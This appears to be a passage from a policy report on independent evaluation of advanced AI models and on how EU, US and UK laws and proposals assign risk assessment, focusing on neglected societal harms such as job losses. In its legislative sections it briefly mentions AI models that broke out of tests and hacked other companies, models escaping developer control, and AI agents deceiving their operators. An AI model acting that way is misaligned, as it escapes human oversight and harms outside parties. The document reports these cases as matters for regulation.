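Even for biological weapons, one of the gravest risks, independent evaluators could design some of the tests. One test checks whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced weapon. Thurnherr and colleagues would leave this test to an AI security institute, because its designers may need classified knowledge and deep access to the model. Another test measures how much a model helps volunteers with a relevant task when it draws only on public information. Its designers need to know biology but don't need secret material or special access. For this test, Thurnherr and colleagues recommend funding several third parties, and possibly also requiring developers to design tests that others can verify.

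The table below applies the eight criteria to the test with volunteers and to a study of whether AI is reducing public trust in news. Thurnherr and colleagues do not discuss the second study.

| Criterion | Weapons test with volunteers | Study of trust in news |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | Biology and biosecurity | Survey research, media and politics |
| Sensitive information | Mostly unclassified | Private records of platforms and developers |
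| Urgency | High if a capable model is close to release | High, because researchers need figures from before trust falls |
| Incentives | Developers would prefer a reassuring result | Developers, platforms, publishers and politicians may all prefer a particular result |
| Access | Ordinary use of one model | Data from many companies |
| Cost | Fairly low for the design | Large surveys, repeated for years |
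| Technical skill | Running trials with volunteers | Separating AI from other causes of distrust |
| Ease of checking | Another team can repeat the trial | Nobody can repeat the years in question |

Many universities would have the skills needed for the first step, but none would have the necessary access, because platforms and developers hold the records and can refuse to share them. The fastest evaluators have an advantage in the second step, whereas a study of trust needs an organisation that will still be asking the same questions in ten years.

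These difficulties arise because the scheme is meant for evaluations, which Thurnherr and colleagues define as assessments of the capabilities and safeguards of one or more AI models. Once someone has designed such a test, other people can run it on the next model. A study of trust is harder to carry out than to design. A good team could write the questionnaire in a few weeks, but someone then has to collect answers for years and obtain data from companies that would rather not provide it. The criteria do not cover whether an organisation can observe many companies, will last, or can compel anyone to hand over records.

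### How nine industries divide the work

Other industries have long had to choose between public inspectors and private auditors. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine cases. Eight were from the United States: aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth was large online platforms in the EU. For each case, they recorded who developed the audit, who collected the evidence and who judged it.

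Public bodies did more of the work where a failure could badly harm outsiders, the risk was uncertain, companies' claims were expensive to check, or the audit involved sensitive information. The researchers call this combination "criticality". Public bodies also did more in markets with a few large firms, which need fewer audits. In aviation, they are heavily involved in developing audits, collecting evidence and judging it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body judges only the auditors.

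Stein and colleagues also rated the conditions in each industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high). Nuclear cybersecurity averaged 2.66 and aviation 2.43, while company accounts and radio devices averaged 1.43. Advanced AI could score from 1.7 to 2.86, because nobody knew how severe its risks were or how many companies would build it. At the low end, AI would resemble industries that rely mostly on private auditors, and at the high end it would call for more public involvement than nuclear cybersecurity does.

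Public inspection needs more staff and is less flexible. A public body cannot easily hire more people when work increases, and it could never test every model of radio device on sale. By the researchers' rough count, US public bodies had about 1,800 people auditing aircraft and 1,200 auditing medical devices, but fewer than 30 auditing radio devices. They adjusted such figures to the size of the American AI industry in 2024 and estimated that a public body would need hundreds of staff to audit advanced AI directly.

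Stein and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison records how governments divided the work but does not measure how well any arrangement performed. Aviation is a reason not to assume that the most public system is the safest. Before two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, the US regulator had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing's own employees.

Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the most sensitive tests of AI models. Private auditors under public oversight could check companies' management and security and run standard benchmarks. They treat systemic impact evaluation as a type of model audit that needs social scientists and perhaps anonymised usage data. This evaluation also has no standard method and is expensive to verify, and the harms it assesses would fall mainly on outsiders. By their reasoning, a public body or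 an auditor it appoints should therefore do the work.

### What companies did with the findings

An independent evaluation reduces a risk only if somebody acts on it. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, 2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence that companies had acted on such evaluations. They identified 1,120 separate findings in 449 reports on leading AI models, which government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

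The researchers then selected 211 adverse findings, each about an identifiable model or developer and pointing to a possible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met stricter criteria for significant risk. For each of the 179, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. They counted a response only if the company had publicly documented it and explicitly linked it to the finding. They found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%.

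Governments did not do much better. The researchers found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had some effect on policy, and only one case involved binding action.

The 86% figure is an upper limit on how often companies did nothing. A company that quietly fixed a fault, or announced a new safeguard without crediting the people who found the problem, would count as not having responded. Companies have good reason to fix some faults quietly, since attackers could use an announcement to work out where to look. But if companies do not disclose what they changed, outsiders cannot tell whether they fixed a fault or ignored it.

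The sample included reports from both government institutes and private evaluators, so these results do not show that companies ignore private evaluators more than public ones. Usually, neither kind could require a company to reply. Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal procedures for access, response, repair and follow-up.

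The study also reveals little about societal risks, because the researchers used developers' own frameworks to select hazards. A report that a model was eliminating clerks' jobs would probably not have qualified, since the main frameworks omit unemployment.

### Who pays, who chooses and what they leave out

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the main ways AI causes harm, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools, which it thinks was probably too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Employers had wide discretion to decide whether the law covered their software, and when researchers checked 391 employers in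 2024, they found only 18 published audits.

Money is the most obvious difficulty. Many evaluators are small organisations that could easily become dependent on the companies they assess, as Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out. An evaluator that needs a company's permission to see its models has a similar problem even if it takes no money. In Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), the Californian legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan recalled evaluators saying they had to be careful "because we want them to let us back in", and wondered what they were avoiding saying.

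Contracts can also give developers control over publication. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) discusses exit clauses, which let a developer withhold adverse findings, so that the public learns only that a review took place. Such clauses may persuade more developers to take part, but they make the published reviews more favorable, on average, than the full set. If ten developers commissioned reviews and the three with the worst results used their exit clauses, the public would see seven fairly good reports.

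Independent evaluators can get better terms from developers. METR, a non-profit evaluator, received non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its Frontier Risk Report and did not need their approval to publish. Charnock and colleagues add that METR still removed some supporting context and did not publicly mark each omission.

Evaluators can also be too close to developers socially. Kalkar and colleagues quote the Center for Democracy and Technology's concern that the two groups share networks and ways of thinking about AI risk, which could produce an ideological "monoculture". Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and includes many people worried about AI catastrophes. Such ties do not make a test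 result wrong, but if most evaluators come from circles that worry mainly about catastrophe, few are likely to choose to study claims clerks.

Developers' descriptions of outside evaluation are narrow too. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, gives outside assessors three functions: confirming a developer's results, testing whether they hold up under another method, and adding skills or staff the developer lacks. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes such evaluations as additional evidence for claims about a model's critical capabilities and safeguards. Evaluators who work this way mostly examine risks the developer has already chosen to examine.

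Even an evaluator with complete freedom would find the work hard. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still difficult to build tests that reliably measure what they are meant to, and that people disagree about which risks matter most. Accrediting evaluators cannot guarantee good results without an agreed method.

### Would a licence remove the conflict of interest?

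Some legislators want governments to license evaluators, and California and Connecticut passed laws on this in 2026. A licensed evaluator is usually called an independent verification organisation, an expert body that checks whether an AI system meets set criteria for safety and trustworthiness. The main argument for licensing is that evaluators who proved too lenient could lose their licences. A licensing body could also require proof of competence and bar evaluators from holding shares in the companies they assess.

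Credit ratings show why a licence may not be enough. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to judge how safe their securities were. The US government had given these agencies an official designation much like a licence. As Kalkar and colleagues recount, a bank that failed to get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Agencies that wanted repeat business had a reason to give high ratings, and many securities built on risky mortgages received the top one.

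An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a stronger remedy. Factories there had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. In the experiment, which the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013, the researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. This is good evidence that changing who chooses and pays the auditor can make audits more honest. But a study of public trust would be harder to check than a chimney's emissions, which a second team can measure again within days.

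Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar system for AI. Companies would pay compulsory fees into a common fund, and a separate administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. Evaluators could not sell advice to the companies they assessed, and their pay would not depend on the result. An arbitrator would settle disputes over access. If a company still withheld information, the evaluator could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so the company could not get a good result that way.

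The researchers work for organisations involved in AI evaluation. These organisations might gain business from such a scheme, though it would also restrict evaluators considerably. The researchers admit that many of the necessary institutions do not yet exist.

Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were considering an industry body to test advanced models before release. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had proposed one similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers and that a government agency oversees. If every developer had to use the same body, none could choose a more lenient evaluator. But the industry might still influence which risks the body tested for.

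Licensing also creates a new dependence, because an evaluator that needs a licence has reason to please whoever grants it. Federal proposals in the United States would give the licensing to CAISI or its parent, the Commerce Department, and CAISI has come under political pressure. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that a non-governmental body could license evaluators instead, much as the non-profit ABET accredits engineering degrees.

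The pooled fund could greatly reduce the financial conflict, but it relies heavily on the state, because only a legislature can make every developer pay into it and open its records. Kalkar and colleagues also describe evaluators' findings as "evidence, not verdicts", and leave regulators, courts, insurers and buyers to decide how to act on them. Independent evaluators would therefore take over much of the assessment, but public authorities would still do much of the work of judging the risks and addressing them.

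### One auditor and many firms

Neither a licence nor a pooled fund would help an auditor see beyond the company it is examining. Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to apply only to a particular version of a system, in a particular use and setting. This is sensible for a tutoring product, which may work well in one school and fail in another. But if four licensed auditors each examined one of the developers in the clerks example, each could be honest and well paid and still miss most of the lost jobs, as the developers' own economists did.

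Auditing the employers would capture more of the loss, but not all of it. Suppose one insurer uses AI to replace 400 clerks and cuts its prices. A rival that uses no AI loses customers to it and dismisses 100 clerks. An audit of the first insurer's system would find 400 lost jobs, and the rival would have no AI system to audit. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving policymakers anonymous summaries of many evaluations, which would help reveal recurring faults. But in this case, all the audits combined would still show 400 lost jobs instead of 500.

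The limitation comes from the auditor's assignment, so an independent organisation with a wider assignment could avoid it. METR's report covered four developers, and the university economists who studied AI and jobs looked at many employers. But METR needed the companies' consent, and the economists needed records that others were willing to share. An independent institute with the same legal access as a statistical office could, in principle, study the whole market for claims clerks as well as that office could.

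Auditors of individual firms could still make such a study more reliable. If the law required every developer to report how many insurance claims its models handled each month, an auditor could check the figure against the developer's logs. The auditor wouldn't need to know anything about unemployment, much as an accountant can check a bank's books without predicting a financial crisis.

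## What do laws and agreements now require of developers and governments?

A study of how AI affects claims clerks would need usage figures from every developer, and an auditor could check those figures if a law made developers report them. In early December 2026, none of the main AI laws in the European Union or the United States required developers to report these figures. The laws deal mostly with dangers that a single model could create. They differ over who must look for those dangers, who decides whether they are acceptable and who can intervene.

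| Arrangement | Who assesses the risk | Who judges it | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer; the European Commission can also test the model | The developer first, then the Commission | The Commission, with fines and limits on sale |
| California's law on advanced AI | The developer | The developer | The state attorney general, if the developer breaks the law or its own framework |
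| US executive order, June 2026 | Federal agencies, if the developer takes part | Nobody named | Nobody, under the order itself |
| Joint Commitment, September 2026 | The developer and an auditor it hires | The developer, with a review by a committee of its board | The developer |
| UK practice | The AI Security Institute, if the developer takes part | Nobody named | Existing regulators, within their own fields |

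### The EU's two groups of risks

The EU passed its AI Act in 2024, and the rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The strictest of these rules cover models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant effect on the EU market. The effect may come from the number of people the models reach, or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread through the many products that other companies build on a model. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

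The developer of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks it could create in the EU. It must also protect the model against cyberattacks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Act makes the developer responsible for studying effects on society, which Weidinger and colleagues left mainly to outsiders. Incident reports provide little information about slow harms, because a serious incident means, roughly, a death or serious injury, major damage to property or the environment, a disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of fundamental rights. For example, an insurer that replaces its clerks with a reliable model causes none of these.

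Developers can show that they meet their duties by following a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in another way that it complies.

The Code requires developers to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's policy on its legal duties covers the same four. The Code is probably why that policy includes manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped from its Preparedness Framework a year earlier. A legal requirement can therefore make a company assess a risk that its own criteria exclude.

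The developer decides which other risks apply. It first lists possible risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. The Code's examples include public mental health, freedom of expression and information, economic security, democratic processes and concentration of power. Unemployment is not among them, though economic security could include it. The developer then considers, for instance, whether each risk depends on the model's advanced capabilities and whether it could significantly affect the EU market. Only the risks it then considers systemic need a full assessment.

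The four developers in the clerks example could follow this procedure honestly and still not fully assess the risk. Each might list job losses, find that its own model had eliminated 50 jobs out of 100,000, and conclude that the effect was too small to be systemic. The Code tells developers to consider what they know about similar models, which might prompt one of them to think about the whole market, but that developer would still lack its rivals' usage figures.

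Developers also have more freedom in judging these wider risks. For each of the four compulsory risks, a developer must define measurable levels based on what the model can do. For the others, it may choose a different standard if such levels don't fit. That freedom is sensible, since no test score corresponds to a given loss of trust in the news, but it makes it harder for the Commission to prove that a developer should have acted.

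The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. A panel of independent scientists can alert it to a danger. The Commission can demand documents, and can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. It can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

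These powers work best against a single developer. The Commission could challenge a company that left concentration of power off its list of risks for no good reason, much as it fined Temu for relying on general information about online shopping. But its power to demand information from developers is mainly for checking compliance, so it is a weak legal basis for collecting monthly usage figures to study employment. And making one of the four developers withdraw its model would save only 50 clerks' jobs.

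A separate part of the Act covers AI systems that employers use to hire, promote or dismiss people. It can protect job applicants from being rejected by a biased system, but it does not require anyone to count the jobs lost to AI.

### How American states define a catastrophe

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. These companies must publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours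 if lives are in immediate danger.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes California's law as a response to an evidence dilemma. AI changes so fast that a government acting early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. California therefore relies on the companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and has public bodies check what the companies say. One of the report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic, both of which have a direct interest in the law.

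So far, California relies more on trusting developers than on checking their work. The state doesn't test models or approve releases, and each company decides how much risk to accept. If a company breaks the promises in its own framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Ziosi acknowledges that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

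SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes almost every societal-level risk. It covers only the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human supervision; or escape the control of its developer or user.

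If 4,000 clerks earning $50,000 a year lost their jobs, their lost wages would total $200 million a year and pass $1 billion after five years. The loss would still not qualify, because wages are not property, the losses would not come from one incident, and replacing workers is not one of the three kinds of conduct. A campaign that destroyed trust in an election would not qualify either if nobody died and no property was lost.

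The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill, does not require a catastrophe to result from a "single incident", unlike the state laws it is compared with in Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Under the draft, a thousand small cyberattacks could together count as a catastrophe, but only if they caused death, serious injury or property damage. To cover unemployment, lawmakers would have to add a new kind of harm.

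As part of a yearly review, California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer" in the state's frontier AI law. Those definitions determine who must obey the law. The department doesn't have to reconsider which harms the law covers.

New York and Illinois have followed California's approach. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. It creates an office inside the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three states' laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The institute, a conservative research group, considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

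That is a good argument for modest laws, but it doesn't justify limiting them to sudden disasters. If a state should collect evidence before it regulates, it could require developers to report usage totals by occupation long before it knew what to do about employment. This would be a small burden on companies compared with testing a model for help with biological weapons. It would also provide data that economists lacked when they studied AI and jobs.

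### What is voluntary in Washington

The US federal government has no general law on advanced AI, so its policy relies on an executive order and a set of promises. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It instructs federal agencies to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

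The order does not require developers to take part in the review. It directs agencies to act, while developers "would be able to" ask whether a model qualifies and give the government access to it. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also describes the review as voluntary. The review gives officials up to 30 days with a model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out using its section on the review to create a compulsory licence or permit for new models. It does not set out what should happen if a test reveals a serious danger.

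The review is voluntary and narrow. A model is "covered" only if it is skilled at cyberattacks, so a model that was poor at hacking but very helpful to someone building a biological weapon would fall outside the review. The government has taken on assessing a danger that developers can also test for themselves, and the order does not address employment, public trust or market power.

In practice, developers seem to have less choice than the text suggests. Anthropic, for instance, withheld a model from the UK's AI Security Institute at the White House's request, though no law required it to. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an AI policy newsletter, describes a proposed system of compulsory approval as, in effect, a formal version of what the administration already does. It lists no cases in which officials refused approval, so this is an informed interpretation,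 not proof of an unofficial licensing system. But companies that sell to the government or fear stricter rules have good reason to treat its requests as instructions.

This voluntary system is hard for outsiders to check because the tests are classified. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reports that agencies faced a lawsuit in September over the framework. Protect Democracy, a campaign group, criticised the agencies for revealing so little about how they test models. Secrecy is reasonable for the details of a cyberattack, but it also hides whether officials treat every company equally.

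Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House on 29 September. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to give staff enough authority to stop models from hacking other systems. They also promised outside assessments, as well as reviews by an independent board committee. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" but announced no means of enforcing it.

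Trump defended self-policing partly by arguing that the models are so complex that outsiders would find it very hard to examine them. The UK institute's tests suggest otherwise. The models' complexity is a better reason to let companies help design the tests than to let them decide how to respond to the results.

On 3 December, the companies agreed to dates for their promises. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that by the end of the year, each company is to have an internal safety team, an external auditor and a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

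In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the agreement as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but one that leaves other questions open. Alex Pascal of Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, thinks that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the harm. The dates in the agreement make it easier to check, because anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But each company will choose and pay its own auditor, as banks did with credit rating agencies, and the auditors will look at controls on models, with no reason to study how the models affect the labour market.

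### Three bills in Congress

By early December, members of Congress had published three detailed proposals for binding federal rules. According to Hashim and colleagues, the proposals share a structure in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up a system for evaluating advanced models, the government could block dangerous ones, and states could keep stronger laws. The proposals differ mainly on who would do the testing.

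| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Lori Trahan (Democrat) |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Standard to meet | Binding federal safety standards | Conditions for a licence | No binding federal safety standards |
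| How the government can intervene | The Commerce Secretary can block a release | No release without approval | It can block a dangerous model |

The SAFE AI Act would give the government the largest part in assessment. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and before it sold them, so officials would no longer have to rely on an invitation or on an auditor the company pays. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office, Jacobs argues that "no industry gets to police itself" and points to models that have broken out of tests and hacked other companies. Maloy, the only Republican among the sponsors, says more gently that companies should be able to show they have done their homework, and that someone outside the company should check it.

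CAISI's 2026 budget was too small to staff a permanent team at every leading developer. Most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider far too long given the pace of AI. The delay would at least give the government time to hire people. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders, however, would start almost at once.

Under one provision, CAISI could make developers keep within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, and maintain meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues explain this as a way to deal with AI that improves itself without people, but it could also matter for societal risks. A limit that bound all developers would delay models that can replace workers. In the clerks example, withdrawing one model saves 50 jobs, while a limit that delayed all four would postpone the loss of all 4,000, which no single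 company's safety policy could do. However, the government would not know how its use of this power affected employment unless another body were measuring it.

In a September essay, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) argues that Congress failed by letting social media companies regulate themselves, and that truly independent monitors should work inside AI companies. The essay mentions disruption to the economy and everyday life as well as threats to security. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, as Targeted News Service reported. The Act relies mainly on licensing, which suits dangers that a test can reveal before release. But an agency that licensed four claims models one at a time could approve each correctly and never consider their joint effect on claims clerks.

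Licensing has had support within the industry as well as among its critics. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, notes that OpenAI called for the licensing of powerful models in 2023. A licence can protect an established company from new rivals, so a developer's support for licensing does not prove that the requirements would be strict. Licensing could also concentrate power further if only the largest firms could afford the process.

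The FRONTIER Act relies most on disclosure. Rep. Trahan and her Republican colleague Jay Obernolte led the original version in July. The text of that version, U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act*, gives its purpose as federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy advanced AI. That version would have applied to any developer whose model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) adds that later substantial changes to the model would count towards that total, so a company could not stay under the limit by training in stages.

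The July bill would have placed heavier duties on larger developers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online summary that calls the bill a "visibility bill at heart", puts the next threshold at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years. It says companies above that threshold would have had to register, publish a safety framework and undergo an independent audit every year. The July bill would also have overridden state laws in three areas. According to Targeted News Service, Trahan published a summary on 19 November of a revised version, which leaves stronger state laws in place. Obernolte had not formally joined the revised bill by early December.

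Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes September talks on separate plans between other senators, the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Developers would have had to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and could have challenged a blocked release in court. The negotiators disagreed over who should run the tests. Cruz said the talks were about catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, which is even narrower than California's definition.

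Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed the broadest of the congressional plans. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that NIST would set standards and that both the government and third parties would test models continuously. A committee aide suggested that tests for biological or nuclear weapons need national security experts, while outside testers might be better at checking whether AI agents deceive the people who run them. Thurnherr and colleagues would similarly sort evaluations by the knowledge and access each one requires.

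Cantwell's plan would also fund worker training and set rules for using AI in important decisions about people. However, the reported outline does not require anyone to find out which workers will need the training.

None of these proposals was law in early December. Trump opposed federal legislation, Duball reports, but Democrats were about to take control of Congress in January. Any law that passes may differ considerably from the current drafts, but the drafts show what legislators think the problem is. They disagree about whether officials, private verifiers or companies should test models, and the main provisions of all three detailed bills concern the model and its release.

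Liability has the same limit. The SAFE AI Act would extend developers' liability to unintended actions their models take against other people. This would help a company whose systems an AI agent had damaged, but a clerk who lost work because their employer bought a model that worked as advertised would have nobody to sue, since nobody would have broken the law.

### Britain's reliance on agreement

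In 2026 the UK had a capable public evaluator but no law requiring developers to cooperate with it. On 30 November, Andy Burnham called for international action in response to the danger that AI could outpace human control. International rules would suit that danger, because a British law cannot stop a company from training a model abroad. But Britain can ask its own insurers how they use AI, and measure how it affects their clerks, without an international agreement.

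Developers made another set of promises in Britain that week, this time without a government as a party. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that accepted ten principles for a "human-centred" approach to AI. The talks began after King Charles invited companies and others to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland, and the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit group, drafted the text. Breaking a public promise can embarrass a company. But neither the King nor the foundation can demand a company's records, and an agreement among developers cannot require a public body to study anything.

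### Who has to watch for slow harms?

The EU's law on platforms, the Digital Services Act, comes closest to such a duty on information. Under it, regulators publish a yearly overview of risks, including threats to elections. The overview covers what people see on large platforms and search engines, but not what they discuss with a chatbot elsewhere.

In November 2025, senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. The bill would require large employers to tell the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had dismissed, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many vacancies they had left unfilled for that reason. The department would publish the results. Counting unfilled vacancies is useful because it could reveal a fall in hiring even where employers dismiss no one.

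The bill's weakness is that it relies on each employer to work out why it cut jobs. Of the two insurers described earlier, the one that used AI could report its 400 dismissals, but its rival would truthfully attribute its own 100 to lost customers. Statisticians would still need payroll records and the developers' usage figures to trace all 500 job losses to AI. Even so, the bill comes closer to measuring a societal-level risk than the bills on advanced models do.

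The table shows whether the main AI rules and proposals require a public body to assess three societal risks. The entries for bills are based on their main provisions.

| Rule or proposal | Employment | Trust in information | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No; developers may consider it under economic security | No; developers must assess manipulation, and the Digital Services Act covers platforms | No; developers should consider it when they list risks |
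| California, New York and Illinois laws on advanced AI | No | No | No |
| US executive order of June 2026 | No; a separate 2025 plan called for a Labor Department research hub | No | No |
| Joint Commitment of September 2026 | No | No | No |
| SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills | No | No | No |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity bill | Yes, the Labor Department | No | No |
| UK practice | No legal duty; the AI Security Institute plans to model the threat | No legal duty; the institute studies how AI influences people | In part; the competition authority has undertaken to monitor partnerships between developers |
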